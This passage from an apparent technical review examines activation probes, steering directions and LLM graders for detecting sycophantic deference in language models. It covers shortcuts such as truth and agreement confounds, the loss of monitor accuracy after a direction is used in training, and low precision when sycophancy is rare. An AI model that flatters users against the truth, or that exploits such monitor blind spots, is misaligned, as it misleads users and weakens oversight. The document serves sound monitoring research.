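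They kept a fact only if Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, accepted the true version and rejected the false one. Like Vennemeyer and colleagues' knowledge filter, this was meant to exclude mistakes caused by missing knowledge. But only 12% of the fact pairs passed, and a model answering "yes" at random 85% of the time would pass about 13%, so many of the facts that passed may have been lucky guesses. Larger models will have learned more of these facts, but for the small ones, some of the "sycophantic" examples are probably just claims that the model can't reliably classify as true or false.

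No model deferred to anyone in this experiment either, because Wu and Wei wrote the replies in advance. They ran the replies through base models, which have not been trained as assistants. On the plain truth task, Wu and Wei also tested the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, and the simpler probe's error was 13% to 40% lower than in the base models. Probes may therefore detect falsehood more easily in the models that people use, but whether they also detect deference more easily is untested.

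### Genuine agreement among the negatives

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) let the reply vary. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the agreement datasets of Vennemeyer and colleagues, using only the activations on the assistant's reply. The positive examples are agreements with false claims. The negative examples are truthful replies, 29% of which are genuine agreements that a probe detecting only agreement would misclassify.

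The detectors were trained on 1,368 examples of each class about cities, translations, companies and general claims, and tested on 1,000 arithmetic examples. The best detector, a difference of means at the last token of the reply, had an AUROC of 0.976 on new examples from the training subjects and 0.879 on arithmetic.

Whether these scores are good depends on what agreement alone would achieve. Disagreements make up 71% of the negatives here, so the same calculation as for the early layers of Qwen3-30B gives an AUROC of:

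0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × ½ = 0.855

The arithmetic score is barely higher. One can also work backwards. Even if the probe ranked every disagreement correctly, its total score requires some minimum success at telling sycophantic from genuine agreement:

| Test set | Overall AUROC | Lowest possible AUROC for sycophantic against genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects | 0.976 | (0.976 − 0.71) / 0.29 = 0.92 |
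| Arithmetic | 0.879 | (0.879 − 0.71) / 0.29 = 0.58 |

This assumes that both test sets have the same mix as the training data. On the familiar subjects, the probe clearly used more than agreement. On arithmetic, it may have been close to guessing when it had to tell sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. The true figure could be higher if the probe made its mistakes on disagreements instead. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check for this shortcut. A single AUROC for sycophantic against genuine agreement would settle the question.

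Truth is again a shortcut, because every negative reply is true and every positive one is false. A probe that detected only false replies would therefore score perfectly. Vennemeyer and colleagues had a fourth group, in which the model wrongly contradicts a user who is right. Adding those replies to the negatives would have penalised a probe that detected only falsehood, just as genuine agreements penalise one that detects only agreement. A probe could still pass by detecting agreement and falsehood together, but it would at least classify all the arithmetic conversations correctly.

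The last token worked best because the replies follow a template ("I believe the city of Bishkek is in …"), and the sycophantic and truthful versions usually differ only in the final word. Averaging over the reply dilutes that difference. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, put 38% of its weight on the answer word in one example and did nearly as well as using the last token. In real conversations, the answer has no fixed place in the reply, so this ranking of methods probably won't hold.

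### Why the best detector may steer badly

Bajwa and Poesio also used their directions for steering, by adding them to the activations. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) detected best on new datasets, while the difference of means had the most effect in steering. For sycophancy, the difference of means detected best and the attention probe's direction steered best.

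A small example shows why the two jobs can need different directions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates:

(s + n, n)

In a simplified case, an activation has two coordinates, (s + n, n), where s is +1 for sycophantic replies and −1 for others, and n is noise from topic and style. Averaging removes the noise, so the difference of means is (2, 0), the direction in which activations move when a reply becomes sycophantic. As a detector, though, this direction measures s + n, which still includes the noise. The direction (1, −1) measures (s + n) − n = s, so it detects sycophancy perfectly. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to sycophancy. A good detector uses any features that help cancel noise, so steering with it changes those features too.

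This explains the usual pattern but not the reversal for sycophancy, which Bajwa and Poesio suggest the data caused. They steered only with directions computed from whole replies, so they never tested steering with their best detector, which came from the last token. The directions averaged over a template may have been too diluted to steer well, while the attention probe had learned to attend to the answer.

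The steering results are also hard to rank because the two measures of success gave conflicting results. For the first, researchers steer the model's activations on a truthful transcript while asking it whether the assistant in that transcript was sycophantic. A score of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and 1 means that the answer moved as far as it would for a truly sycophantic transcript. For the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 rates the sycophancy of new replies from 1 to 10. On arithmetic, steering with the difference of means at a strength of 1 scored −0.92 on the first measure, so the model's answer shifted toward less sycophancy. But the rated sycophancy of its own replies rose from about 1 to 9.4. Those replies scored only 4.2 out of 10 for coherence, and each rating is an average over 24 replies.

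The researchers steered at layers 6 to 10 but detected at layer 19. In the models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested, genuine and sycophantic agreement were still hard to tell apart in early layers, so steering there may have affected agreement in general. A monitor can still work, since it only has to detect sycophancy, but a developer who wants to correct the model after an alert shouldn't assume that subtracting the probe's direction will work.

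### Keeping topic out of the training data

Many public datasets for safety probes leak their labels through vocabulary. Wu and Wei tested 14 of them with a classifier based only on which words and word pairs occur, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. A probe trained on such data may learn to detect topics instead of behaviour.

Topic-matched pairs address part of this problem by making topic cancel out, as balancing did for the skewed vaccine direction. Topic-separated test sets address another part by showing whether a probe has learned a different rule for each topic.

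Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, incidentally tested what matching contributes, though with medical queries rather than sycophancy. They sorted 79,658 Czech searches from a cancer centre's website into topic clusters and kept each cluster within a single set. They then computed difference-of-means directions for three properties of a query: medical urgency, psychological urgency and the sensitivity of its subject. To create matched pairs for the two kinds of urgency, they had a language model rewrite harmless queries as urgent ones on the same topic. They had no matched pairs for sensitivity, so they compared most of the sensitive queries with the average of all the administrative ones.

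| Direction | Positive examples with a matched partner | Share of score variation explained by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 79% | 12% |
| Psychological urgency | 54% | 22% |
| Topic sensitivity | 0% | 81% |

The sensitivity direction mostly separated clinical questions from administrative ones. Sensitivity depends on topic by definition, so some of the 81% is legitimate. But the direction also did poorly at its actual task of distinguishing emotionally heavy subjects from ordinary medical ones, which Řeháček and colleagues attribute to the missing pairs.

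Pairs have their own weakness, because anything the rewriting changes consistently, such as length or tone, adds up in the average just as the intended property does. The researchers asked the rewriting model to keep length and tone constant. Wu and Wei's dialogues avoid most of this problem because only one name changes, but a text classifier could still often tell true given names from false ones by their spelling (AUROC 0.85), since a person called Genichi is more likely to have the given name Gen'ichi than Angelo. The sycophancy test set also includes given names.

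The same method for a stance probe would pair deferential and independent replies to the same question and hold out whole subjects for testing. This controls for topic but can't control for truth, because in every pair the truth of the reply changes along with its label.

### When the model changes

A monitor also has to handle updates to the model. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one way to detect gradual change. A persona vector is a difference-of-means direction for a trait such as sycophancy, computed from replies the model writes when told to show the trait and when told to avoid it. A developer can track the model's position along the sycophancy vector during a conversation, or compare its position before and after fine-tuning, to see whether the model is becoming more sycophantic.

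Tracking drift is easier than judging single replies because differences in topic and tone largely cancel when averaged over thousands of conversations, as they did in the sentiment experiments, provided that users keep asking about the same mix of things. But when the model is instructed to write the contrasting replies used to build a persona vector, those replies may differ mainly in the instructions behind them. Lie detectors trained on instructed deception had this problem. The contrast also doesn't force the vector to distinguish flattery from agreeing because the user is right.

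Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a similar direction to change how a model learns. They worked with OLMo-3 7B, in which, as Blank and colleagues found, preference training raises sycophancy although the data contains hardly any examples of it. Fel and colleagues computed a sycophancy direction v before that stage. During training, they penalised the model whenever its preference for one reply over another depended on the activation's position along v:

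penalty = (slope of the preference along v × position along v)²

The penalty discourages the model from basing its preferences on sycophancy, but the model can still represent it. Sycophancy stayed near its level before preference training, while benchmark scores rose almost as much as usual. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Using the direction to remove 30,000 suspicious pairs from the data had only a small effect.

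After this training, the original direction was a worse monitor, and its AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. If scores follow a bell curve and the threshold allows false alarms on 5% of replies, the direction would have caught 90% of sycophantic replies before training and 67% after. A newly trained linear probe was still perfect. A probe that developers have used in training can lose accuracy even when a new probe can still find the same property, so they need to retest it on fresh labelled examples.

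Another result from Fel and colleagues is more worrying for everyday monitoring. The parts of the preference data that scored highest on the sycophancy direction showed much the same patterns as those that scored highest on a random direction. A language model asked to describe these passages mostly mentioned formatting, boilerplate and the boundaries of texts, and it mentioned agreement only for the first eight layers. The data contained very little sycophancy, but that will often be true in use as well, so a direction that separates prepared examples almost perfectly may still give its highest scores to something else in ordinary text.

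### How many alerts would be right

Rarity causes trouble even for a probe that measures the right thing. Suppose that 1% of replies are sycophantic, and that a probe catches 90% of them and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 replies, 100 are sycophantic and 9,900 aren't. The probe flags 90 of the first group and 495 of the second, so the share of alerts that are correct, called precision, is:

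90 / (90 + 495) = 15%

On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, the same probe would have a precision of 95%, only because its target is more common there. Most of the test sets in this section are balanced or nearly so.

These rates aren't pessimistic. Under the bell-curve assumption, 90% detection at 5% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98, which is the level that Wu and Wei's fit gives for the largest Qwen2.5 model with a million labels. Raising the threshold makes alerts more reliable but misses more cases:

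| False-alarm rate | Sycophantic replies caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 72 | 99 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 10 | 81% |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.879, Bajwa and Poesio's best arithmetic result, would do much worse. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would catch about 25 of the 100, with a precision of 20%. Real scores may have longer tails than a bell curve, which matters most at the strictest thresholds, so a developer should measure these rates directly. Wu and Wei found that their formulas can be refitted to miss rates at 1% and 0.1% false alarms about as accurately as to AUROC, which would help with planning.

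It also matters which replies cause the false alarms. Suppose a probe perfectly detects false claims by users but detects nothing else. Among 10,000 conversations, 600 users say something false, and the model gives way to 100 of them and corrects the other 500. The probe flags all 600, so its precision is 17%, about the same as before, but the false alarms are now the 500 conversations in which the model corrected the user. If the developer penalised the model for these alerts, the model could learn to stop correcting people.

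Rare behaviour also leaves few examples to train on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with as few as one positive example. One of their two tasks was honesty under pressure, where a prompt might say that the user's boss insists on a wrong date. They kept only questions that the model, Llama-3.3-70B, answered correctly without pressure. With one to ten positives, using all 340 negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the better probes by 0.055 on average. On the other task, spam detection, adding one synthetic example for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty for each made the probes worse.

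A developer can start training a probe with a handful of confirmed cases of sycophancy and many ordinary replies. The ordinary replies should include plenty of genuine agreements and corrections, because random conversations may contain too few of either to train the probe to distinguish them from sycophancy.

### Monitors that only read the text

A language model can also judge replies by reading them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a grader at Meta that does this. It first labels the validity of each claim the user makes, then sorts the reply into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. It reports inappropriate agreement when the reply fails to challenge a claim that it should have challenged. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 examples (92%) and did equally well on 99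 held-out examples.

The grader assesses the claim and the reply separately, so it can handle the corrections and genuine agreements that a probe for falsehood or a probe for agreement can misclassify. But its alerts are also unreliable when sycophancy is rare. If it misclassified 8% of sycophantic replies and 8% of other replies, and only 1% of replies were sycophantic, about 10% of its alerts would be correct. It is also slow because it has to generate text for each reply.

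Řeháček and colleagues measured the trade-off on their medical queries. They scored agreement with oncologists on a scale where 1 is perfect and larger disagreements cost more:

| | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Two oncologists with each other | 0.78 | 0.96 |

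The probe handled about 30 times as many queries per second as the smallest of these models. Its scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose its settings on the same 90 queries used to test it. Only GPT-5.4's advantage on psychological urgency was clearly more than chance.

Urgency is visible in the query itself, so a strong text-based monitor should detect it better than a probe. Deference depends partly on what the model would otherwise have said, which activations might reveal even when the text doesn't. So far, the evidence that probes have this advantage is modest. Probes beat a small language model at detecting motivated reasoning, but they had been trained on labelled examples. In dialogues where a user objects to a fact or an opinion, a classifier trained on the text did nearly as well as the probes.

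A developer could probably get good results with the least computation by running the probe on every reply and then checking only those it flags. A probe with the rates above would flag 585 of 10,000 replies. For each of these, the developer could remove the user's opinion from the conversation, run the model again and have a language model compare the two answers. This adds under 6% to the number of replies generated, and it tests directly for deference as defined. The developer would still miss any deferential replies that the probe did not flag.

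### Opinions

Checking for false claims can't identify deference about opinions, because a claim like "tea is better than coffee" can't be marked true or false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader has separate labels for claims that are contested, based on values or faith, or about personal experience, and it judges whether a reply should have qualified or challenged them. This covers cases where a user presents one side of a contested question as settled, but not cases where the model adopts a user's reasonable preference and would have dropped it for the next user.

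Such users may be common, since assistants increasingly have information about the people they talk to. In tests on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before a message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A profile also makes monitoring harder, because a probe trained without profiles could respond to the description of the user instead of to the reply.

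Labels for opinions have to come from comparing several replies to the same question:

| Answer when nobody states a view | Answer to a tea drinker | Answer to a coffee drinker | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | tea | tea | none |
| tea | tea | coffee | to the coffee drinker |
| coffee | tea | coffee | to the tea drinker |
| coffee | coffee | coffee | none |

When a model tells a tea drinker that tea is better, it is genuinely agreeing in the first two rows and deferring in the third. Many models decline to choose when asked neutrally, so measuring how much a user's view shifts the probability of each answer would be better than checking whether the answer flips.

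A probe trained on these labels could learn which opinions the model tends to hold on each topic and flag the others. Testing it on new topics would rule that out. Even then, it might detect any conflict between the reply and the model's usual view, including in a speech the user asked for, so the negative examples should include requested speeches. The labels for earlier probes of deference on opinions covered only backing down after an objection, so they miss cases where the model agrees from the first message. Nobody seems to have trained a probe on labels from users with opposite views and tested it on new topics, although Buchan's paired statements about tea, coffee and other preferences would be a start.
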